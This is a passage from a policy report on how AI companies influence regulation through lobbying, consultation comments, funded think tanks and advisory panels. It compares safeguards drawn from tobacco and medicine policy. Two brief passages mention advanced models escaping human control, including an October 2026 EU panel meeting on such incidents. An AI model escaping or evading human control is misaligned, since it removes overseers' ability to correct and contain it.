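Lobbying appeared in ten of the 25 articles the experts had collected, but in only about two of the 75 from Reuters. Officials moving to or from companies appeared in six of the 25 and four of the 75. Lobbying continued during the summits, but a news agency covering a summit mostly reports speeches, lawsuits and announcements, whereas the experts had been collecting investigations into influence. The figures therefore depend heavily on which stories the researchers read. In the interviews, by contrast, lobbying and similar advocacy ranked second.

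A news story can cover a private meeting only if someone reveals it, and it will seldom include what the company asked for. It may quote a think tank's report without mentioning who paid for it, since the reporter may not know. It can't cover a paper that a think tank decided not to write. News coverage also quotes some groups more than others. Birhane and colleagues cite an analysis in which 67% of the quotations in *New York Times* coverage of AI came from technology companies and 6% from civil society. A count of arguments in the press will therefore include many company arguments even when officials are ignoring them. Oleart and Flores Moleón's coding of the finished EU Code had a similar limit.

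### Comments on the AI Action Plan

Written submissions are better evidence of what each group wanted. In January 2025 President Trump ordered officials to draw up an AI Action Plan within 180 days, and the White House asked the public for suggestions. NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research, published 10,068 responses. According to *AI in every home*, an analysis by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, only about 755 came from organisations and the vast majority from individuals.

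For *The People Have Spoken*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) read 45 of the submissions closely and used a language model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, to sort all of them. The table shows the main concerns of the groups they describe.

| Who commented | Risks they stressed | What they asked for |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Meta and Amazon | Loss of American leadership, conflicting state laws, shortage of electricity | Federal rules that override state laws, faster building of power supplies |
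| Anthropic | Theft of models, misuse that threatens national security | Government tests of powerful models, tighter export controls |
| Microsoft, IBM and Intel | Public distrust, insecure systems | Mostly voluntary standards that depend on how risky each use is |
| Venture capital firms | Compliance costs and legal liability for start-ups | Few duties on developers, federal rules that override state laws |
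| Rights groups and a Harvard research group | Discrimination in jobs, credit, housing and policing; surveillance; manipulation of voters | Bias audits, public notice and legal redress |
| 463 comments strongly opposed to AI | Use of creative work without permission, job losses, environmental damage | Stronger legal protection or a halt to development |

Companies rarely mentioned discrimination and, with the notable exception of Anthropic, rarely argued for safety measures against the most dangerous models. Similarly, in the Senate and in the drafting of the EU's Code, companies were comfortable discussing weapons and cyberattacks but left discrimination to campaigners. It is hard to judge from a company's letter why it raised a risk. One expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed suggested that large companies might want laws requiring what they already do, so that competitors would have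 to bear the same costs. Another thought that some companies simply agreed that public health and safety should come first.

Carvão and colleagues' categories make it hard to compare companies with everyone else. They counted 16 comments from large technology companies, 249 from smaller ones and 9,318 from "civil society". That last group includes individuals, universities, governments, banks and all trade associations, even those that represent technology companies. So few organisations commented that more than nine in ten of the group must have been individuals.

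The model also discarded 485 comments as off-topic or too vague. Carvão and colleagues quote two of them, one of which called AI a "huckster scam" with no place in America's future. They explain that such comments contained no proposal that anyone could act on. That is a reasonable rule for a study of policy ideas, but it also removes some of the people who object to AI most. To check the model, they compared its answers with those of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. The two agreed on the type of commenter in about 99% of cases and on outlook in about 85%, but two models can share the same mistake. The study is a working paper without formal review, and its first author is a former IBM executive who now invests in technology companies.

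#### Whose concerns reached the plan

*Whose Voice Counts?* (Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues, 2026) compared the topics in the comments with those in the published plan, using topic modelling, a technique that groups words which tend to occur together. Individuals wrote mostly about how AI affects people's lives, while other groups wrote more about developing it. The plan mainly reflected the private sector's concerns about security, policy and development.

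The president's order set the plan's aims before the consultation began. NITRD's page describes those aims as sustaining "America's AI dominance" and avoiding burdensome requirements on private companies. Officials could therefore have written a plan that matched the companies' submissions better than the individuals' without reading any comments, so the match does not by itself show that they listened to companies and ignored the public. Companies may well have influenced the order itself, but the comments would not show that.

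The share of comments from each group is also a poor guide to influence. *Lost in Translation* (2025), which compares AI consultations in three countries, found that the mix of respondents varied greatly and attributed this partly to how governments asked for comments. In Australia, 36% of the roughly 447 respondents were individuals, 24% were firms and 15% were think tanks and universities. In the American consultation, individuals sent more than 90% of comments, but the resulting plan seems to have reflected their views least.

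### The evidence that companies cite

One worry about technical consultations is that companies will overwhelm officials with research that nobody else has the means to check. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this worry by extracting every source cited in 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI.

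In comments of equal length, universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as companies, and universities cited research papers about eight times as often. Older studies mentioned by Tran and colleagues found that opponents of American tobacco rules relied more than supporters on sources with conflicts of interest and on work that had not been peer reviewed, and that food companies responding to public health consultations cited their own evidence more than others did. In the AI comments, by contrast, about half of company submissions cited the company's own work, a share not reliably different from that of other groups. Across all groups, 38 organisations accounted for 55% of self-citations, including 13 civil society groups and ten companies.

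This is good evidence against the simplest version of the worry, but counting citations doesn't measure how much information a company provides. A company's most useful material is often something only it knows, such as the cost or results of a test, which it can state without citing a source. Companies also share the work with trade associations, which cited legal sources about three times as often as individual companies did, so counting the two separately makes the industry look less well prepared than it is. Tran and colleagues could not examine whether the evidence changed anything, because many of the proposals have not yet led to rules.

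### How this compares with research on other industries

Research on AI policy now describes what companies say as well as studies of tobacco, medicine and finance do, but it has shown much less about how what they say affects policy.

| Question | Best evidence elsewhere | Nearest equivalent in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Do funded groups take the funder's side? | Positions of 158 organisations on opioid guidelines, sorted by funding | Comments sorted by type of organisation, not by funding |
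| Did money change what a group did? | The same company and non-profit compared before and after a grant | None |
| Did officials grant a company's requests? | Requests matched to changes in 25 financial rules | Topics matched to the AI Action Plan; a few leaked requests compared with drafts of the EU's Code |
| What did companies say in private? | Thousands of internal tobacco documents | Anonymous interviews and some leaked papers |

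Part of the gap comes from timing. Researchers can match requests to changes only by comparing a proposed rule with the final one, and the United States has few of either for general-purpose AI. The tobacco documents became public through lawsuits that took decades to arrive. Meanwhile, language models have made comments much easier to sort, which helps explain why AI research already has large samples but few tests of whether those comments changed policy.

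The study missing from the first row would not be difficult to do. Comments on the Action Plan from about 755 organisations are public, many think tanks list their donors, and American foundations report their grants to the tax authorities. A researcher could check whether groups with money from AI companies opposed state laws more often than similar groups without it, and whether groups with money from foundations concerned about AI risk asked for more testing. No such study seems to exist, and it could not show whether the money changed groups' positions or went to groups that already held them.

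To test whether funding changes what recipients say about AI policy, researchers need grants with clear dates, like those that Bertrand and colleagues used. OpenAI's August 2026 grants to 14 projects are a possible start. Any recipient that commented on the Action Plan in 2025 has a public record of its views from before the grant, which researchers could compare with what it publishes in 2027. The best comparison group would be the applicants that OpenAI turned down, but only OpenAI knows who they are unless they come forward.

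## Which safeguards limit paid influence?

Governments can guard against paid influence without first proving that AI companies have bought any. In other fields, they have limited officials' contact with an industry, made companies disclose payments, opened advisory meetings to the public, funded participants who could not otherwise attend, and excluded advisers with conflicts of interest. Researchers know a fair amount about whether officials follow such rules but much less about whether the rules change policy.

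### Limits on contact

The strictest rule is Article 5.3 of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, which requires the treaty's parties, about 180 of them, to protect tobacco policy from the "commercial and other vested interests" of the industry. WHO's *Guidelines for implementation of Article 5.3*, published in 2008, recommend that officials deal with tobacco companies only as far as they must to regulate them, and in public whenever possible. Officials should refuse partnerships with the industry, voluntary codes that would replace binding rules, and any legislation it has helped to draft. They should keep its employees off advisory bodies and give no policy contracts to firms with conflicting interests. These rules also cover anyone working to further the industry's interests, so officials should have stayed away from the forum that the European Policy Centre ran for British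 American Tobacco, provided they knew who was behind it.

WHO bases this on the principle that the conflict between the tobacco industry's interests and public health is "fundamental and irreconcilable". Cigarettes harm people who use them as intended, so a health policy that works reduces the industry's sales. Officials also lose little by keeping their distance from the industry, because they can learn what smoking does from doctors.

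*Controlling corporate influence in health policy making?* (Fooks, Smith and colleagues, 2017) compares the laws, codes and official reports of 155 countries with 24 of WHO's recommendations under Article 5.3 of its tobacco control treaty. On average, countries had acted on 16% of the recommendations, or about four each. Two-thirds of the countries had reported taking measures under Article 5.3, but of those that had taken any, 83% had adopted fewer than a third of the recommendations. Most of the measures were general laws on conflicts of interest or political donations, unrelated to tobacco.

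New measures usually applied only to the health ministry, so a tobacco company can still lobby the finance or trade ministry. It can send a third party, or get into discussions about tobacco tax by offering to help fight cigarette smuggling. It can also push for new procedures that the guidelines don't cover, as British American Tobacco did with cost-benefit analysis.

The 16% is a rough figure. The researchers probably missed unwritten practices, because only 15 of the 104 countries they emailed replied, but they also gave full credit for partial measures. They did not test whether countries that followed more of the advice went on to pass stronger tobacco laws, which would be the most useful evidence. Governments are still adding rules, and a handbook from the tobacco-control group GGTC (2025) collects national examples, including penalties and disclosure clauses, for legislators to copy.

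#### Does the principle hold for AI companies?

An irreconcilable conflict is harder to find in AI. When a hospital buys a good diagnostic system, the hospital, its patients and the seller all benefit. Their interests conflict on particular questions, such as how much testing a provider must pay for or who compensates a victim. People who believe that more capable models are likely to escape human control may see an irreconcilable conflict, because they think the product is most dangerous when its makers succeed. Few governments act as if they believe this, and the European Commission's Apply AI Strategy exists to promote the technology.

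Regulators also need the companies' knowledge. In *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, a policy brief for the Canadian research institute Mila, von Knebel argues that almost all the expertise needed to govern the most advanced systems is inside the firms that build them. He thinks regulators don't have to choose between isolation from these firms and dependence on them, and should build their own expertise while getting outside knowledge under safeguards.

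Article 5.3 of the WHO tobacco control treaty allows contact with industry that regulation strictly requires, so under a similar rule the AI Office could still question a provider about its safety tests. It would find it harder to justify a private workshop where providers commented on a draft of their own obligations, unless it published the minutes.

Some of the rules would transfer easily to AI. The rule on contractors would have required the Commission to look harder at the three firms with ties to model providers that it hired for the Code of Practice. The rule against accepting voluntary codes in place of binding law is relevant to the promises companies made at the Seoul summit.

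The ban on dealing with anyone who furthers the industry's interests would have much greater drawbacks in AI policy. Tobacco companies are few and easy to identify, but banks, car makers and hospitals all develop AI, and many university researchers depend on company money or computing power. A rule that broad would exclude much of the field.

### Disclosure

Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually every policy against conflicts of interest includes disclosure. Disclosure is popular because it takes little effort and lets everyone keep taking part.

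In the United States, drug and device makers must report their payments to doctors and teaching hospitals, and the government publishes them in a searchable database called Open Payments. But this requirement does not cover payments to patient groups, so the database would not have revealed the opioid makers' grants to the groups that opposed the CDC's guideline.

Lobbying registers have similar gaps. In the United States, lobbyists report who pays them, how much, which subjects they worked on and which agencies or houses of Congress they contacted. They need not report what they asked for, and people whose lobbying takes up less than a fifth of their work for a client do not have to register. In the EU, organisations enter their lobbying budgets in a public register, and senior Commission officials publish lists of their meetings with them. These lists made it possible to count how many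 of the officials' AI meetings were with industry. Neither register covers what a company says at a think tank's private round table.

American think tanks do not have to name their donors. The Quincy Institute, a foreign policy think tank, runs a tracker that scores others on how openly they report their funding and adds up what they have received from governments and Pentagon contractors. Such trackers rely mainly on what think tanks choose to publish, so they give the least open ones low scores but show little about who funds them. No tracker seems to cover funding from both AI companies and foundations concerned with AI risk.

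#### When disclosure backfires

The best-known experiment on disclosing conflicts of interest suggests that disclosure can make advice worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked volunteers to guess the value of the coins in a jar that they saw only briefly and from a distance. Other volunteers, who saw the jar much better, advised them. Some advisers were paid more when the guess was accurate and others when it was high, and some of those paid more for high guesses had to disclose this. The advisers who disclosed their incentive recommended even higher figures than those who did not. The guessers trusted them less, but not by enough to offset the extra exaggeration.

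Suppose a jar holds $18. An adviser with a hidden incentive suggests $20, and the guesser takes off $2 out of general caution and gets it right. If the adviser instead discloses the incentive and suggests $24, the guesser takes off $4 but still ends up $2 too high.

Cain and colleagues give two reasons for the exaggeration. Advisers expect listeners to discount their advice, so they raise the figure to compensate. They may also feel that having given fair warning frees them from the duty to be impartial. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) describes later experiments that examined both mechanisms and found one remedy. People corrected for biased advice better when they saw it directly beside unbiased advice.

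Other experiments have found that disclosure helps, but Cain and Banker (2020) argue in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that it works best in laboratories where it is unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. That criticism matters for think tanks, whose researchers mostly believe what they write. A reader who learns that Google helped pay for a sincere, well-argued report has no obvious way to work out how much to discount it.

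Still, the coin jar experiment is a poor model of a policy debate in some respects. The guessers could consult only one adviser, while an official can also ask a rival company or a consumer group, and will probably meet the same lobbyist again. Disclosure also helps people other than the listener, such as the child safety groups that left OpenAI's coalition once they knew who was funding it. And Bertrand and colleagues could study corporate grants only because American foundations must list their grants in their tax returns.

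Disclosure in AI policy would therefore be most useful if outsiders could analyse it. Think tanks could publish each donor's name, the amount and the date, and list any relevant donations on the first page of a report or letter. CERRE already names the sponsors in each publication, though not the sums. The main drawback is that donors to unpopular causes may have good reasons to stay anonymous. Requiring disclosure only above a minimum amount would protect the smaller ones.

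### Rules for advisory meetings

The US Congress passed the Federal Advisory Committee Act in 1972 because advisory groups had multiplied without consistent rules. The act covers groups that the president or an agency sets up or uses for advice and that include at least one member from outside the federal government. There were 1,021 such committees in 2023. According to *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)* (Stuessy and Marchsteiner, 2024), a committee must have a charter, make its records available, announce its meetings, and open them to the public unless the agency gives a written reason for closing one. A federal official must call each meeting, approve the agenda and attend. The membership must be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented".

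A court has already applied the openness rule to an AI policy commission. Congress created the National Security Commission on AI in 2018. Eric Schmidt chaired it, and its 15 members included executives from Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon and Google. In its first year or so it held five full meetings and received more than 100 briefings, all in private. The privacy group EPIC sued, and in June 2020 a judge ordered the commission to announce its meetings, admit the public and release its records.

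The commission approved its final report in March 2021, after a series of public meetings. EPIC welcomed proposals such as compulsory risk assessments but complained that the report set no binding limits on the use of AI. The report was also the source of the $32 billion research target that senators adopted in 2024. Holding public meetings in the second half of its term evidently did not turn the commission against its members' interests, although nobody knows what it would have written in private. By the time those meetings began, the members had settled on their working groups and published an interim report.

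#### How private forums escape

The Act applies to a group that the government "utilized", but officials and courts read that word narrowly, to mean that an agency actually manages or controls the group. The FDA could therefore treat IMMPACT as a private body outside the Act's rules, even though agency officials sat on the steering committee. *Federal Advisory Committee Act*, a chapter in a legal handbook, summarises a 1999 case in which the Environmental Protection Agency had paid a consultant to assemble an expert panel and kept the right to approve its members. The court held that the agency had neither established nor utilised the panel.

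The Act covers only groups whose members work together to advise the president or an agency, according to ACUS, a federal agency that studies government procedure. The Senate's AI forums did not qualify because they advised Congress. A meeting where each company gives only its own opinion does not qualify either. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the White House reviewed a draft framework for testing new AI models with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, and had no plans to publish it. Officials could probably describe that meeting as one where each company gave only its own opinion. The testing is voluntary, so the companies were discussing a procedure they could decline.

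The Act also exempts the Federal Reserve. That August, Democratic legislators asked its chairman, Kevin Warsh, to add workers' representatives to an AI task force on which three members had "direct financial ties to the AI industry" (Bracken, 2026, *Democrats stump for labor representation on Fed's AI task force*). Because of the exemption, the Act gave the legislators no right to a balanced panel.

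#### Weak rules on balance

Even where the Act applies, the balance requirement is easy to satisfy on paper. An agency that creates a committee on its own initiative must submit a plan for finding a range of members. The president sets the balance of a presidential committee in the order creating it.

The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology shows how little a safeguard can mean in practice. *White House Announces PCAST Members* (Taylor, 2026) reported that only one of the first 13 members, announced in March 2026, was a university scientist. Almost all the others were current or former chief executives of technology companies, including Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. In Trump's first term, eight of the 15 members were university scientists and only two were chief executives. The White House said it would appoint more members, up to a limit of 24.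 *All 13 of Trump's first science advisors have a financial stake* (2026), in the trade publication R&D World, found that all 13 had money in AI.

In October the White House's AI task force asked this council for a report on the risks of AI, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity, and the control and accountability of models (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). The council may write a good report, since its members understand the technology and have reputations to protect. But they would also bear much of the cost of any strict rules it recommended.

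Formal committees take time and money from an agency, so officials have a reason to prefer a forum that somebody else organises and pays for. Openness can also make members more guarded, as newcomers at the Federal Reserve became when they learned that others would read the transcripts. If the Act is extended to private forums, it should therefore impose fewer rules on them than on formal committees. An agency could let its staff join a forum's steering committee or attend regularly only if the organisers publish the participants, the fees and the companies' written submissions. The discussion could remain private.

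Officials could also publish what they did with the advice. Von Knebel describes how Peru's telecommunications and energy regulators release a table with each final rule that lists every commenter, their comments and the regulator's reasons for accepting or rejecting them. If the EU's Code had come with such a table, readers could have seen who asked the drafters to move discrimination off the mandatory list and how the drafters answered.

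### Paying for other participants

Governments can also pay for companies' critics to attend, without restricting the companies. The Canada Energy Regulator, for instance, funds non-profit groups and individuals to prepare evidence on a project and take part in hearings.

Taking part in standards work is also expensive. ANEC, the European consumer group for standards, warns organisations that drafting a standard takes a lot of time and that many will have to hire an expert. ANEC can send a representative to any CEN or CENELEC committee, including the AI committee JTC 21, to comment on drafts but not to vote.

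The EU pays for ANEC's general work on standards, but foundations have paid for much of its extra work on AI. The Mercator Foundation financed a project from 2022 to 2024 in which ANEC and the consumer organisation BEUC tried to get consumers' interests into the standards. In 2025 the European AI & Society Fund, which pools money from several foundations, paid for a task force of nine consumer experts from eight countries. They trained in standards work, met officials of the AI Office and followed the committee's drafts through the year. ANEC also received money to train other civil society groups and used it to produce a checklist for judging whether a draft standard protects fundamental rights.

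It is unclear how much this has changed the standards. ANEC reports its meetings, training and comments, but not which clauses it got adopted. A researcher could find out by comparing the group's comments with successive drafts, if the committee released both. Counting participants would not be enough, because one competent person who attends every meeting may achieve more than nine who come occasionally.

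Public funding makes a group dependent on the government. Foundation grants are often short, and the foundation chooses the subject. A pooled fund is more secure because no single donor can end a project by withdrawing. Pooling helps less when all the donors want the same thing. The companies and foundations behind the AI Safety Fund, for instance, were all interested in the risks of advanced models.

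Wei and colleagues recommend independent funding for work on AI and more technical expertise in government and civil society. The funding could come from a compulsory levy on model providers, which a public body would divide among researchers, consumer groups and unions. A company could not threaten to stop paying, so recipients would lose their main reason to please it. The providers would object to paying for their opponents, and whoever ran the public body would become a target for lobbying.

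Governments with their own technical staff would need less outside advice, but those staff have to be independent of politicians as well as companies, and public money would not protect them from political influence. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that officials at the US government's AI testing centre, an independent division of the Commerce Department, had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

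### Conflict rules for advisers

Advisers can have a financial interest even when a committee is official, open and free to join, as on the FDA's committee on opioid labels. The Federal Advisory Committee Act contains no conflict-of-interest rules, though separate ethics laws apply to some members.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets stricter rules for the scientific panel that advises the AI Office and national authorities on enforcing the AI Act. Panel members can alert the office to systemic risks and advise it on how to test and classify models. During their two-year term, they may not have a job or contract with any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models that could affect their independence. They must declare any interest that others might reasonably see as compromising, including those of close family members. The Commission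 publishes the declarations and can dismiss members who break the rules.

According to the European Commission, most of the new panel's 60 members are academics, and the rest work for public bodies, independent research organisations or civil society. By contrast, only four of the 52 members of the expert group that wrote the EU's ethics guidelines in 2019 were ethicists, and von Knebel quotes a participant who complained of the group's "extreme industrial weight".

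Excluding company staff could have deprived the panel of practical knowledge that regulators lack, but the rules provide other ways to get it. If three members ask, the panel's chair can have officials organise a hearing with companies and other interested groups, and the Commission publishes who took part and what the panel concluded. A member leading a task can also ask the AI Office to demand information from a provider, if a third of the panel supports the request. Companies can therefore supply evidence without helping to interpret it. The same arrangement would suit most forums where companies now sit beside officials.

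The rules still leave room for influence. An expert can join a provider the day after the term ends, because there is no waiting period. The ban does not mention shares, which the expert need only declare. A company can also fund the expert's university, which may affect the expert's career without any personal contract. The wording on independence could also allow a minor contract, depending on how strictly the AI Office interprets it.

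The ban doesn't cover philanthropic money. An expert whose employer depends on a foundation with strong views about AI risk can join the panel, and must declare the link only if it might reasonably seem to compromise them. Members can also have non-financial interests. Yoshua Bengio, for example, led one of the groups that wrote the Code and now sits on the panel that advises on enforcing the law behind it.

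Banning foundation grants as well would exclude many of the people who study dangerous capabilities outside companies, so requiring participants to declare these grants seems better. The declarations should also cover an employer's large donors, whether companies or foundations.

It is too early to tell whether the panel gives different advice from one that includes companies. In October 2026 it held a special meeting on monitoring models, self-improving AI, and incidents in which models had escaped control. Company researchers worry about these subjects too, so excluding company employees does not necessarily lead a panel to focus on harms that companies prefer to avoid.

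### Which safeguard fits which channel

The safeguards differ most in how far they reach beyond official bodies, where most paid influence takes place.

| Safeguard | Funded think tanks | Paid seats | Closed deliberation | Way round it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on contact | Useful only if officials treat funded groups as part of the industry | Officials stay away from the forum | Any necessary meeting takes place in public | Approach another ministry or send a third party |
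| Disclosure | Readers learn who paid | Outsiders learn who paid and how much | Outsiders learn who attended but not what they asked for | Pay through an intermediary |
| Advisory committee rules | No effect | Apply only if the government controls the forum | Apply only if the government controls the forum | Use a private forum |
| Funding for other participants | Pays for rival research | Pays for rival participants | Puts critics in the room | Outspend them |
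| Conflict rules for advisers | No direct effect | Keep company staff off official panels | Little effect | Fund the adviser's employer, or hire the adviser later |

A government that tightens only one of these rules may move the influence elsewhere. If company staff cannot join an official panel, a think tank the companies fund becomes a more valuable place to make their case. Tobacco companies adapted this way when health ministries stopped meeting them.

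Some of the safeguards work better together. Disclosure gives an official reason to treat a report with some suspicion, and a second report from a group with different funding helps the official judge how much. A second group is also the only safeguard in the table that protects against a think tank quietly dropping a subject its donors dislike. No register would record that decision, but the other group could still raise the subject.
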